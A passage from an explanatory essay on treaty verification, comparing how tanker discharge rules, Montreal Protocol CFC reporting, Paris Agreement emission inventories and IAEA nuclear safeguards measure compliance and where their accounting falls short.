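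The voyage limit is an even better test. Inspectors could check this discharge rule at oil-loading ports, which are fixed and much less numerous than ships, but compliance still fell short of that with the equipment rules. One likely reason is that exporting countries gained little by delaying their customers over oil that would wash up on other countries' beaches.

Mitchell gives four reasons why the equipment rules succeeded. They made behaviour more transparent, they carried strong and credible sanctions, they cost governments less because they built on existing institutions, and they prevented violations instead of merely deterring them. Having few sites to check is not one of the four, although it may make some of them easier to achieve. Mitchell again attributes the success to rules that prevented most violations in a companion article, *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (1994).

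A U.S. Coast Guard circular on the equipment rules provides for plan submissions, boardings and inspections for both American and foreign tankers. New ships had to carry a pollution-prevention certificate by October 1983 and other ships by October 1984, according to a later Coast Guard circular. The certificate's supplement, which the Marine Mammal Commission reproduces, is a checklist of fitted equipment, including whether the oil content meter has a recording device. If a ship's condition does not match its certificate, Singapore's *Prevention of Pollution of the Sea (Oil) Regulations 2006* require the surveyor to keep it in port until it can sail without an unreasonable threat to the sea. Detaining a tanker costs its operator money every day and does not require a court verdict first.

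Punishing a discharge is harder. According to the US National Academies, legal action by the flag state generally takes precedence over action by the country whose port or waters are involved. The exceptions are when the discharge causes major damage to a coastal state or the flag state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules.

Governments have partly overcome this by requiring ships to record their discharges. MARPOL requires tankers above 150 gross tons to carry monitors that continuously record the oil content of what they pump overboard, as the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003) describes. False entries in a ship's oil record book are still there when the ship docks. US prosecutors have come to rely mainly on these entries, and less on proof of a discharge in American waters, according to Mondaq's *Current Trends in MARPOL Enforcement*.

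### What a factory has in common with a tanker

A chemical plant, like the ballast tanks, is large, fixed and easy to find. But exceeding a production limit is more like a discharge, because the surplus tonnes leave by truck or ship and the plant looks the same the next morning. The evidence is in the plant's records, its purchases of raw materials and the stock on site, so inspectors depend on documents much as the American prosecutors do. Having few sites to inspect gives them time to study the documents closely, but it does not make a surplus visible.

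Checking became easier when the Montreal Protocol moved from halving CFC production to ending it. At a factory that made nothing else, inspectors could then check whether the plant was running instead of measuring how much it produced. But plants can keep running to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals or for other permitted uses, and inspectors then have to compare quantities again.

Several of Greene's other influences on monitoring are unrelated to the number of sites. One is whether a non-specialist can recognise the good. His example is a customs officer who has to tell a protected parrot from a similar but unprotected parakeet. CFCs pose the same sort of problem if a legal refrigerant comes in identical cylinders. Another influence is why a government first collected its figures. Farmers are likely to report too few cattle to a tax office and too many to an office that pays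 subsidies, so a country's statistics can be tidy but biased in a predictable direction.

Greene notes that treaties can reduce this second problem by setting limits relative to a baseline year, as the Montreal Protocol did with 1986. If a government always records 10 per cent too little, it will report 90 tonnes when the true figure is 100 and 45 when it is 50, so its reports will still correctly show that production has halved. This does not work if the government changes its counting method after the baseline year, or if it starts to under-report only once the limit takes effect.

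Greene also lists the number and type of people involved, and here having few sites can be a disadvantage. Activities that involve many ordinary civilians are harder to hide than isolated work by soldiers or officials. Cheating at 417 small plants would require 417 sets of managers and workers to keep quiet, compared with one set at a single large plant. Competitors, customers and former employees could notice something wrong at a commercial CFC factory. A government-run enrichment plant inside a military zone has far fewer outside witnesses, so inspectors have to find out more for themselves.

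## Greenhouse gases: checking millions of sources

The world has well over a billion motor vehicles and about 1.5 billion cattle, and nearly all of them emit greenhouse gases. Inspectors cannot visit them all, so governments calculate their countries' emissions under climate agreements, and outside experts review the calculations. This system works far better for some gases than for others, and the number of sources explains less of the difference than one might expect.

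### How a country calculates its emissions

Each line of a national inventory is activity data (how much of something happened in the country that year) multiplied by an emission factor (how much gas each unit releases). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, publishes default factors for countries that have not worked out their own.

Suppose a country burns a million tonnes of diesel in a year. By the IPCC's defaults, a tonne of diesel contains 43 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule releases 74.1 kg of carbon dioxide:

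*1,000,000 t × 43 GJ/t × 74.1 kg/GJ ≈ 3.19 million tonnes of carbon dioxide*

If the sales figures and the emission factor could each be off by 2 per cent, and the errors are independent, the emissions estimate is uncertain by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 per cent. The margin is small because nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide and fuel companies already record their sales for tax.

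The same method gives a much less certain estimate for cattle. The default factor for beef cattle in Western Europe is 57 kg of methane per animal per year, so a million animals emit 57,000 tonnes. Under the Paris Agreement, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is equivalent to about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the IPCC warns that such a default factor may be wrong by 30 to 50 per cent. If the cattle census is accurate to 5 per cent and the factor to 30 per cent, the combined uncertainty is about 30.4 per cent. A perfect census would only reduce it to 30 per cent. Sending inspectors to count the cattle on every farm would therefore barely improve the estimate, because almost all the uncertainty is in how much methane each animal produces.

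Nitrous oxide from fertiliser is even harder to check, because fertiliser lacks the fixed link to emissions that fuel has. Soil bacteria turn some of the nitrogen in fertiliser into the gas, and the IPCC's 2006 guidelines put the share at 1 per cent, with a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Inspectors could count and visit fertiliser factories, but even exact production figures would leave a tenfold range in the estimated emissions.

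### Who files and who reviews

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires each member to file a biennial transparency report containing its national inventory and an account of progress towards its own climate target. The first reports were due by the end of 2024. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) explains that the least developed countries and small island states may decide for themselves when to file. UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, whose secretariat collects the reports.

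By 17 November 2026, 140 of the Agreement's 194 members had filed reports. Expert teams had completed 112 reviews, and 80 members had taken part in the last stage, a public session with other governments. These counts appear in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft prepared for the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. Governments never adopted it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

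The missing reports would cover a relatively small share of global emissions. The first 137 covered about 85 per cent, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2026) calls the first round a solid start, but finds that the public stage drew far less attention from governments and campaigners than its designers intended.

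A group of 43 mostly industrialised parties, including the European Union, also owes the UN an inventory every year. By August 2026 all had filed except the United States, according to UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026). Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the United States has also left the Paris Agreement for a second time. The rest of the group emitted 8.85 billion tonnes in 2024, measured as carbon dioxide and excluding land use. The United States emits around 6 billion tonnes a year, so the record is missing about two-fifths of the group's emissions. Because governments file the reports, one large country's refusal can leave a wide gap even when the emissions come from millions of sources.

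In Greene's terms, the Agreement's system does a fair amount of monitoring but very little assessing. Expert reviewers work mainly from documents. They check whether a report is complete and whether the government used the agreed methods, but the Agreement's rules forbid them to judge whether the government's target is adequate. Each government sets its own target and has no legal duty to reach it.

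The reviews also require many experts. The first 50, completed in 2024 and 2025, involved more than 300, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026). The countries filing the reports are short of staff too. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 countries say they rely on a few trained people, and more than 20 say they rely on foreign consultants for work such as compiling the inventory.

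A government that files nothing faces little pressure. In July 2026 the Agreement's compliance committee found that 105 members had met the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not, according to UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Its strongest step so far has been to name the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, which had filed neither a climate target nor a report and had not answered its letters, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. The committee invited them to a meeting, which gives it much less leverage than a port has when it detains a tanker.

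Even a government that files on time reports old figures. The inventories filed in 2026 covered emissions only through 2024, so other countries may not learn of a rise in emissions until two years after it happens.

### How uncertain the figures are

In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC estimated the uncertainty in world emissions of each gas as a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The table shows these ranges beside the UNFCCC's figures for each gas's share of the industrialised group's emissions.

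| Gas | Share of the group's emissions, 2024 | Uncertainty of world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fuel and industry | 81.0% | ±8% |
| Methane | 12.6% | ±30% |
| Nitrous oxide | 4.5% | ±60% |
| Fluorinated gases | 2.0% | ±30% |
| Carbon dioxide from land use | counted separately | ±70% |

Countries with good fuel statistics usually report a margin of uncertainty of a few per cent for carbon dioxide, which is smaller than the world figure. Carbon dioxide makes up 81 per cent of the group's emissions, so a margin of 3 per cent would add about 2.4 percentage points of uncertainty to the total. Methane makes up only an eighth of emissions, but it would add about 3.8 points if the world range for methane applies to these countries.

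Land use is the least certain of all, because forests and soils both absorb and release carbon, and governments have to estimate the balance. In 2026 governments were still revising their figures for 1990. Of the 41 parties that made revisions, 35 changed their 1990 total by less than 1 per cent when land use was left out, but only 21 did when it was included. Finland's total changed by 0.03 per cent without land use and fell by 12.95 per cent with it. These revisions show how much a change of data or method can matter, though they are not margins of error. They also weaken Greene's remedy of measuring progress against a baseline year, because the baseline itself can change by an eighth 36 years later.

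### Many sources, or many chosen points

A tax or limit on carbon can apply upstream, where fossil fuels enter the economy, or downstream, where the carbon reaches the air (Brookings 2014). The upstream option is available for most emissions in a country like the United States, where carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels makes up about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions (Metcalf 2019).

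Metcalf and Weisbach's *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009) gives the best-known estimate of how many businesses an upstream rule would need to regulate. It finds that a tax on a few thousand businesses, mainly coal mines, oil refineries and gas-processing plants, would cover about 80 per cent of US emissions. The January 2009 draft puts the number of businesses at fewer than 3,000.

Further points add much less coverage. *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), a paper advocating such a tax, estimates that about 2,300 points would cover 80 per cent of emissions and about 6,000 would cover nearly 90 per cent. On average, each of the additional 3,700 points covers about a thirteenth as much as each of the first 2,300.

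These estimates show that fossil carbon dioxide has millions of sources largely because of where in the supply chain one counts them. But 3,000 points in one country is still far more than a dozen worldwide. Inspectors making 240 random visits a year would have an 8 per cent chance of reaching any given point. Upstream regulation works at that scale mainly because fuel is valuable and taxed, so buyers, sellers and the tax office all keep records that can be compared.

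Fossil fuels look even more concentrated when counted by company. The Carbon Majors database, run by the think tank InfluenceMap, attributes emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. Its 2024 edition linked 57 producers to 80 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022. In the 2025 edition, 36 companies accounted for half of the emissions in 2023. These figures have the same weakness as the count of CFC firms, because one state company can own hundreds of sites. The 2024 edition also treats some national coal industries, including China's, as one producer each. Inspectors would still have to check thousands of mines and hundreds of thousands of wells.

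Governments have so far counted carbon where people burn it. Norway reported 44 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, but burning the oil and gas it exports adds more than ten times as much to other countries' inventories. A limit on extraction would involve far fewer parties than a limit on combustion, but it would put most of the burden on countries that depend on selling fuel. The governments whose cooperation inspectors needed most would therefore oppose the limit.

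The large emissions trading systems regulate sites between fuel producers and individual consumers. The European Union's system covers roughly 9,000 power stations and factories, which produce about 40 per cent of its emissions. Each operator must have an accredited verifier check its annual report, and pays a fine of at least €100 for every tonne it emits without a permit. Nearly all operators comply. For road and heating fuel, the EU has planned a second system that regulates fuel suppliers instead of drivers and households.

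China's trading system covered about 2,200 power companies at first. In 2025 the government added about 1,500 producers of steel, cement and aluminium, which brought coverage to more than 60 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. False data has caused more trouble there than the number of sites, because the carbon content of coal burned last year is easy to misstate even though the power station itself is impossible to hide. In March 2022 China's environment ministry named four consulting and testing firms for falsifying data, including results from coal samples that determine how much carbon a plant has to report.

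A government that can license, audit and fine sites can therefore check thousands of them. No international body has those powers over a country's power stations, and having few sites to check matters most when inspectors have little authority and small budgets.

Emissions from farming and land use are inherently diffuse, and inspectors can't avoid checking many sources by monitoring a different stage of production. Nobody sells the methane from cattle or rice fields, no earlier product determines how much is emitted, and conditions vary from one farm to the next.

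### Large methane leaks seen from space

Methane from oil and gas falls between the two cases. Wells, pipelines and compressors are numerous, but a small share of them can cause a large share of the leaks. Standard emission factors describe normal equipment, so they can miss the worst failures. Alvarez and colleagues (2018) combined measurements from American oil and gas regions and estimated that the industry leaked about 60 per cent more methane than the official inventory reported.

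Satellites can now find the largest of these leaks without the operator's cooperation. TROPOMI, a European instrument launched in 2017, maps methane over most of the planet every day but can detect only very large plumes. Other satellites can then examine single sites in finer detail. Using TROPOMI's data for 2019 and 2020, Lauvaux and colleagues (2022) found about 1,200 very large releases from oil and gas operations, which together made up roughly 8 to 12 per cent of the industry's methane emissions worldwide.

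The number of wells hardly limits the detection of leaks this large, because one instrument passes over all the wells. It misses most smaller leaks, and cloud, water and snow interfere with its measurements. Cattle and rice fields emit methane too diffusely to appear as separate plumes.

Detecting emissions has also proved easier than getting a response. The UN Environment Programme runs a service that sends satellite alerts to governments and companies. In 2024 it reported that it had sent about 1,200 alerts over two years and received substantive answers to 1 per cent of them. By October 2025 the response rate had risen to about 12 per cent of more than 3,500 alerts. In Algeria, an operator repaired a leak that had been running since at least 1999. Most of the other alerts went unanswered, although operators can often recover part of the cost of repairing a leak by selling the gas.

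### Why the ozone treaty worked better

Two well-known comparisons of the ozone and climate treaties give the number of producers a smaller part than the argument about verification would suggest.

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), explains the difference by what each treaty offered the United States. An American government analysis from the 1980s estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mainly from avoided skin cancer. It put the benefit of the United States making the cuts alone at $1,373 billion, still about 65 times the cost. Leading studies suggested that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, would bring the United States costs far greater than its benefits. Sunstein's argument depends on American officials having believed these figures, and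 he does not vouch for their accuracy.

On Sunstein's account, the number of CFC producers had little to do with American support. A country that gains from cutting even if nobody else does has little reason to cheat, and can sign without being sure that others will comply. The account fits other governments less well, since Britain opposed strong controls out of concern for its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. Some members therefore needed a reason to trust the rest.

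Substitutes explain much of the low cost. American industry began to shift its position in 1986, apparently because companies were making progress on safe replacements for CFCs, and the eventual cost was even lower than the forecast. DuPont and other producers could sell the replacements themselves. But fossil fuels supplied around 80 per cent of the world's energy when governments negotiated Kyoto. Nothing could replace them cheaply in most uses, and a complete list of every mine and well would not have changed that.

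The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its Kyoto target, and its government had given up on meeting it. Canada's own reporting had made the shortfall public, so better verification would have added nothing.

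Barrett's argument does give the number of producers an indirect role. If only some countries cut emissions, factories that use a lot of energy may move to the others, which he calls trade leakage. A tax at the border could offset this, but customs officers would need to know how much carbon was emitted in making each product. That amount can differ greatly between two identical products from the same country, depending for instance on how the factory's electricity was generated. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty were easier to apply, because the controlled good was itself being shipped.

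He therefore proposes splitting the climate problem into separate agreements for individual gases and sectors, each with its own means of enforcement. A single treaty that covers everything is only as enforceable as its least enforceable part. This is a reason to look for the parts of the problem that resemble CFCs.

Governments later did this for one group of gases. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol counted them as emissions, along with other greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments also added them to the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies make HFCs in factories, so the Montreal Protocol's existing system of production and trade figures could cover them. HFCs had both a small number of producers and workable substitutes in most uses, so this case cannot separate the two explanations.

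The number of sources does not predict where emissions fell in the UNFCCC's figures for the industrialised group. Between 1990 and 2024, emissions from power stations, refineries and other energy plants, which are large and comparatively few, fell by 34.0 per cent. Emissions from fuel burned mainly in homes, offices and farms, with their millions of boilers, fell by the same percentage, while transport emissions rose by 7.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because part of the decline comes from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990.

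Cost has probably been a larger obstacle than measurement to cutting fossil carbon dioxide, since governments can measure these emissions well and have still been slow to reduce them. When the Antalya summit broke down in November 2026, delegates were arguing about carbon capture, money and whether to mention the transition away from fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian. The accuracy of emission figures was not among the main disputes. Methane from farms, nitrous oxide and emissions from land use would still be hard to measure even if cutting them cost nothing.

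## Measuring output at declared CFC and nuclear plants

The argument's third premise is that inspectors can measure what a known plant makes. The Montreal Protocol and the nuclear safeguards system both rely on bookkeeping to do this, but nuclear safeguards have a much smaller margin for error. Losing track of 1 per cent of a country's CFCs adds about 1 per cent to the damage, whereas 1 per cent of the plutonium that a large reprocessing plant separates in a year is ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA calls a significant quantity.

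### How the Montreal Protocol counts production

The Protocol's 1987 definition of production subtracted only the amount destroyed. In 1990 governments amended it to also subtract feedstock, the amount entirely used up as an ingredient in making other chemicals. The definition of consumption stayed the same.

Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11, destroys 200 tonnes and uses 3,000 tonnes as feedstock. It also imports 500 tonnes and exports 1,300 tonnes.

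*production = 10,000 − 200 − 3,000 = 6,800 t*

*consumption = 6,800 + 500 − 1,300 = 6,000 t*

Under the 1987 definition, the same country would have had to report 9,800 tonnes of production and 9,000 tonnes of consumption. The amendment therefore lowers both figures by 3,000 tonnes, although the factory still makes as much as before.

The amendment also makes the figures harder to check. Someone at the CFC plant can measure the 10,000 tonnes, but the 3,000-tonne figure depends on what the buyer does with the chemical. If the buyer consumed only 2,000 tonnes and sold the rest to refrigerator repairers, the true production figure would be 7,800 tonnes, and an inspector at the CFC plant couldn't tell. Inspectors would have to visit the customers too, which would add sites to check.

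Raw material purchases provide a check on a plant's declared output. The chemistry of the reaction requires at least 1.27 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride per tonne of CFC-12, and at least 1.12 tonnes per tonne of CFC-11. A producer that bought 12,700 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and declared 8,000 tonnes of CFC-12 would still have to account for about 2,500 tonnes of the raw material. It might be in storage, or the producer might have used it to make another 2,000 tonnes of CFC-12. The check works only if the purchase records are complete.

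### Reports without inspectors

The Protocol has no standing inspectorate to make such checks. Governments send annual figures for each chemical to the treaty's secretariat in Nairobi, which compiles them. Victor (1996) describes the first years of this system in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. The secretariat checked whether incoming figures were reasonable and wrote to the government if they were not. Its reports to the treaty's Implementation Committee, a group of ten member countries, dealt only with missing figures. The committee had the power to check accuracy but had not tried to, and no member had formally questioned another's figures.

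In 1994 a third of the members had not reported their data for 1992, and in 1995 about half had not reported for 1993. By 1994 baseline figures were also overdue from 51 developing countries and nine others. Without these figures, nobody could calculate whether those countries had made the required cuts.

Pressure from the committee helped somewhat. In 1993 it asked nine countries to explain why they had persistently failed to report. Six attended the meeting, and five countries brought their figures or sent them shortly beforehand. The risk of losing funding had a stronger effect. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays for projects in developing countries, including data collection. When the committee recommended that Mauritania lose its developing-country status, and with it access to the fund, the missing figures arrived within days.

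But a complete set of reports can still be wrong. In 1995 the reported consumption of Kuwait and Lebanon exceeded the per-person limit for the Protocol's more lenient rules. Kuwait then said its halon figure contained a typographical error, Lebanon disputed the population estimate used in the calculation, and both countries dropped back below the limit. Both corrections may have been honest, but the committee normally took governments' figures as given.

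The share of CFC tonnage missing from the record was probably much smaller than the share of reports missing. Most of the late reporters were developing countries, few of which made CFCs. Russia, a large producer, was the important exception. It did not answer repeated requests even for estimates, and it supplied its full baseline data only when it needed the committee to approve its plan for returning to compliance. Because so few countries made CFCs, one producer that failed to report could leave more tonnage unrecorded than dozens of importing countries.

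Nobody had systematically tested the data, but Victor thought their quality had not yet been much of a problem, partly because of the nature of industrial chemicals, and expected more trouble with greenhouse gases. That seems plausible, since a factory has to know how much it sells.

Outside teams did later visit some CFC plants. When the Multilateral Fund paid producers in China and India to close, the World Bank sent teams to compare the plants' production logs with their use of raw materials. The governments had accepted these visits as a condition of the money, so the visits created no general right to inspect. They also did not prevent undeclared plants from making CFC-11 in the 2010s.

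### Losses from feedstock use

The feedstock exemption assumes that hardly any of the chemical escapes before the factory converts it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argues in its briefing *Maximising the Montreal Protocol's Potential for Urgent Global Climate Action* that this assumption is wrong. It reports that production and imports of ozone-depleting chemicals for feedstock reached about 1.9 million tonnes in 2022, 66 per cent more than ten years earlier. That is more than twice the 1987 output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 recorded in the industry survey, though the chemicals differ in how much ozone they can destroy.

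About half of the feedstock tonnage is HCFC-22, a refrigerant that factories also use to make other fluorine chemicals. Making HCFC-22 creates a by-product, HFC-23, which warms the climate 14,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A plant can account for every tonne of HCFC-22 and still do considerable damage if it vents the HFC-23.

Carbon tetrachloride leaks can matter even when they are a small share of production. The world produced 358,000 tonnes in 2022, mainly for use as feedstock. The Protocol's technical panel, as reported by the Environmental Investigation Agency, estimates that about 8,000 tonnes, or roughly 2 per cent of production, escaped during feedstock use and related industrial processes. Many factory managers might consider that loss tolerable. Another 21,500 tonnes came from other sources, including old waste and chemical plants that release it without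 using it as feedstock.

The group's upper estimate of greenhouse gas emissions from fluorochemical production is 492 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The group campaigns for a narrower exemption, but it derived the figure from published scientific studies. Atmospheric measurements support the general concern. *Global Increase of Ozone-Depleting Chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* (Luke Western and colleagues, 2023) found rising emissions of five less common CFCs, even though the Protocol had banned their production for most uses. Three of the five can escape during the manufacture of HFCs. Combined emissions of all five in 2020 were equivalent to about 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

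Neither estimate shows which plants are responsible. The technical panel says that governments do not report emissions or locations for most production facilities, and that exact production figures may be unavailable because of commercial confidentiality. The industry may have fairly few plants, but that does not help outsiders who do not know where they are.

### The nuclear material balance

Nuclear accounting also begins with the operator. In Britain, for example, every holder of civil nuclear material, including enrichment and reprocessing companies, must have a system to account for it, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards annual report 2025*. Governments pass the figures to the IAEA. Unlike the ozone secretariat, the agency then sends inspectors to check the records against the material.

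The inspectors draw up a material balance for a defined area of a plant over a set period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock*

If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 300 kg left. If inspectors find 285 kg, the material unaccounted for is 15 kg.

This figure is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has diverted material, because scales and laboratory instruments are slightly inaccurate and some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. Inspectors must therefore decide whether the figure is larger than normal error could explain. Under the IAEA's rules from the 1960s, which still apply in India, Israel and Pakistan, a government must report at once if the missing amount exceeds the losses the agency has accepted as normal for that plant. A plant with larger normal losses can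 lose more material before the government must report it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints these rules in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

For planning purposes, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 0.2 per cent of throughput at enrichment plants and 1 per cent for plutonium at reprocessing plants. Measurements at reprocessing plants are less accurate mainly because the operator has to measure both the volume of the dissolved fuel, which is intensely radioactive, and its plutonium concentration.

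### Plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel

Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If the fuel contains 1 per cent plutonium, the plant would separate 8 tonnes of plutonium each year. An error of 1 per cent in measuring that plutonium would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

A diversion of 80 kg would still be hard to distinguish from measurement error. The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, so a plant that diverted nothing would show a difference of more than 80 kg, in either direction, in about one year out of three. For the IAEA to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation, or 264 kg.

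The table applies this calculation to three cases. It leaves out the error in measuring the stock inside the plant, and including that error would make all three results somewhat worse.

| Balance | Plutonium throughput | 1% error | Smallest loss reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant, yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg (33 significant quantities) |
| One plant, monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg (about 3) |
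| One of ten smaller plants, yearly | 800 kg | 8 kg | 26 kg (about 3) |

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990). He calculated that for an 800-tonne plant with a 1 per cent error, the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect was more than 30 significant quantities. He concluded that accounting alone could not meet the agency's goal of detecting the loss of one.

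Drawing up the balance more often helps against a sudden theft. It works less well against someone who removes 5 kg every month, because each loss is far below the 22 kg that a monthly balance can reliably detect. After a year, 60 kg would be gone. Adding the monthly results together helps only if their errors are independent, in which case the error for the year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. If the same badly calibrated tank reads 1 per cent too high every month, the errors do not cancel out, and the yearly error is 80 kg again.

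Japan's older and smaller plant at Tokai shows how long such a discrepancy can last. In 2003, after the plant had operated for about 25 years, the government said that 206 kg of plutonium, roughly 3 per cent of the expected total, was unaccounted for. It later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay. There is no evidence that anyone diverted the plutonium. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and it remained unaccounted for even though the plant had IAEA inspectors and the government cooperated.

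### Cameras, seals and inspectors on site

In response to Miller's argument, the IAEA says that accounting is only part of the system. Before a reprocessing plant starts up, inspectors can check its pipes and tanks against the design, which is much harder once the equipment is radioactive. They then monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave, using cameras, radiation detectors and instruments that track the liquid in the tanks. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a valve. Inspectors can be present whenever a large plant is operating.

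By the end of 2018 the IAEA had 1,563 cameras at 277 facilities, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). It checked about 24,800 seals that year. It also had 171 monitoring systems that worked without an inspector present, 16 of which measured liquid volumes. Instruments at 137 facilities sent data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, so staff there could notice a broken camera without waiting for the next visit.

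Constant monitoring also makes the checks faster. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA 2026), but in 2018 the median time from taking a uranium sample to the final evaluation was 118 days. At Rokkasho the IAEA runs a laboratory at the plant, so plutonium samples don't have to go to Austria. An on-site laboratory makes sense for one very large plant but would be hard to justify at dozens of small ones.

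Cameras and seals can show that nobody used a known exit, but they cannot measure how much plutonium is in a tank. Miller doubted that they could make up for a large measurement error, because nobody can say exactly how likely they are to detect a diversion. A camera on a door, for example, will not detect plutonium leaving through a pipe that the inspectors do not know about.

In April 2005, operators at the British reprocessing plant THORP found that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed concrete cell for months. About 83,000 litres had leaked, containing roughly 160 kg of plutonium. The plant's accounts had already shown a discrepancy, but staff had been slow to accept that it was real. The plutonium never left the building, so containment worked even though the measurements had not led to prompt action. Because nobody was trying to hide the loss, the case does not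 test how well inspectors would detect a deliberate diversion.

### Inside a centrifuge plant

Uranium is easier to measure at an enrichment plant. It arrives and leaves as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders, which inspectors can count and weigh. They use a radiation detector to estimate the enrichment through the cylinder wall and take small samples for more precise laboratory analysis. They then compare the results with the operator's records.

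An enrichment plant might turn about 1,400 tonnes of natural uranium into 170 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4 per cent enrichment each year. The natural uranium contains about 10 tonnes of uranium-235, so an error of 0.2 per cent is about 20 kg. The smallest reliably detectable loss is 3.3 times that, or about 66 kg. A significant quantity at this level of enrichment is 75 kg of uranium-235, so accounting can just about meet the goal. For a plant five times as large, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 330 kg, more than four significant quantities. Several commercial plants are now at or near that size.

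The greater danger is that the operator uses the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium instead of reactor fuel. The smaller of these two plants has a capacity of about a million separative work units a year. In principle, it could do the enrichment work for one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in about two days, plus the time needed to rearrange the pipes between the centrifuges. If the operator also brought in undeclared uranium and took all of it away afterward, weighing the declared cylinders would not reveal this.

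Inspectors therefore need to see the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stand. Operators were reluctant to let them in because the centrifuge design is a commercial secret and could help another country build a plant. Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany worked on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of 1980 to 1983.

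They agreed on between four and 12 unannounced visits a year to the halls at a plant with a capacity of up to a million units. The operator has to admit the inspectors within about two hours of their request. The inspectors follow an agreed route and look for changes in the pipework and for equipment that does not belong there. Two hours is enough time to cover sensitive parts, but probably not to dismantle an arrangement for making weapon-grade uranium. Inspectors also continue to make routine visits to check the cylinders.

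In the 1990s inspectors also began wiping surfaces with small cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories. Uranium hexafluoride leaves microscopic particles wherever it escapes, and these show how far the plant has enriched it. Long after the operator has removed the product, a few particles can still reveal that the plant made highly enriched uranium. Swipe samples cannot show how much the plant made, so inspectors still need the material balance.

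The compromise over access depended on having few producers. Six countries owned or were developing the relevant technology, so they could negotiate a common standard that suited their plants. Hundreds of operators with different machines would have found it much harder to agree.

### The inspectors' time

The IAEA concentrates its inspections on these plants. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency identifies the routes by which a country could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. The agency checks short routes more often and more intensively if they involve enrichment, reprocessing or weapon-usable material.

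Outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA had 26 enrichment and reprocessing plants under safeguards in 2018. They made up less than 4 per cent of all facilities but took 1,523 of the 6,328 person-days of inspection, or about 24 per cent. That is an average of 59 person-days per plant, compared with about seven for a power reactor.

Iran accounts for much of this. Its three enrichment plants took 603 person-days of inspection under the special arrangements of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Without Iran, the sensitive plants' share falls to about 17 per cent. But the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was shut down in 2018, and it would have needed far more inspection in full operation. The share therefore depends heavily on what a few plants are doing in a given year.

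The agency carried out 64 inspections at the five enrichment plants in countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. That is about 13 per plant, or roughly one a month plus an annual stocktaking. It carried out 238 at the three Iranian plants, visiting each every four or five days on average. The agency could manage this at three plants, but doing the same at all 721 facilities on its list would have taken about 57,000 inspections, compared with the 2,195 it carried out in total that year.

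The standard safeguards agreement also limits how many routine inspection days a plant must accept. For a plant that handles plutonium, the annual maximum is 30 person-days multiplied by the square root of its throughput in kilograms:

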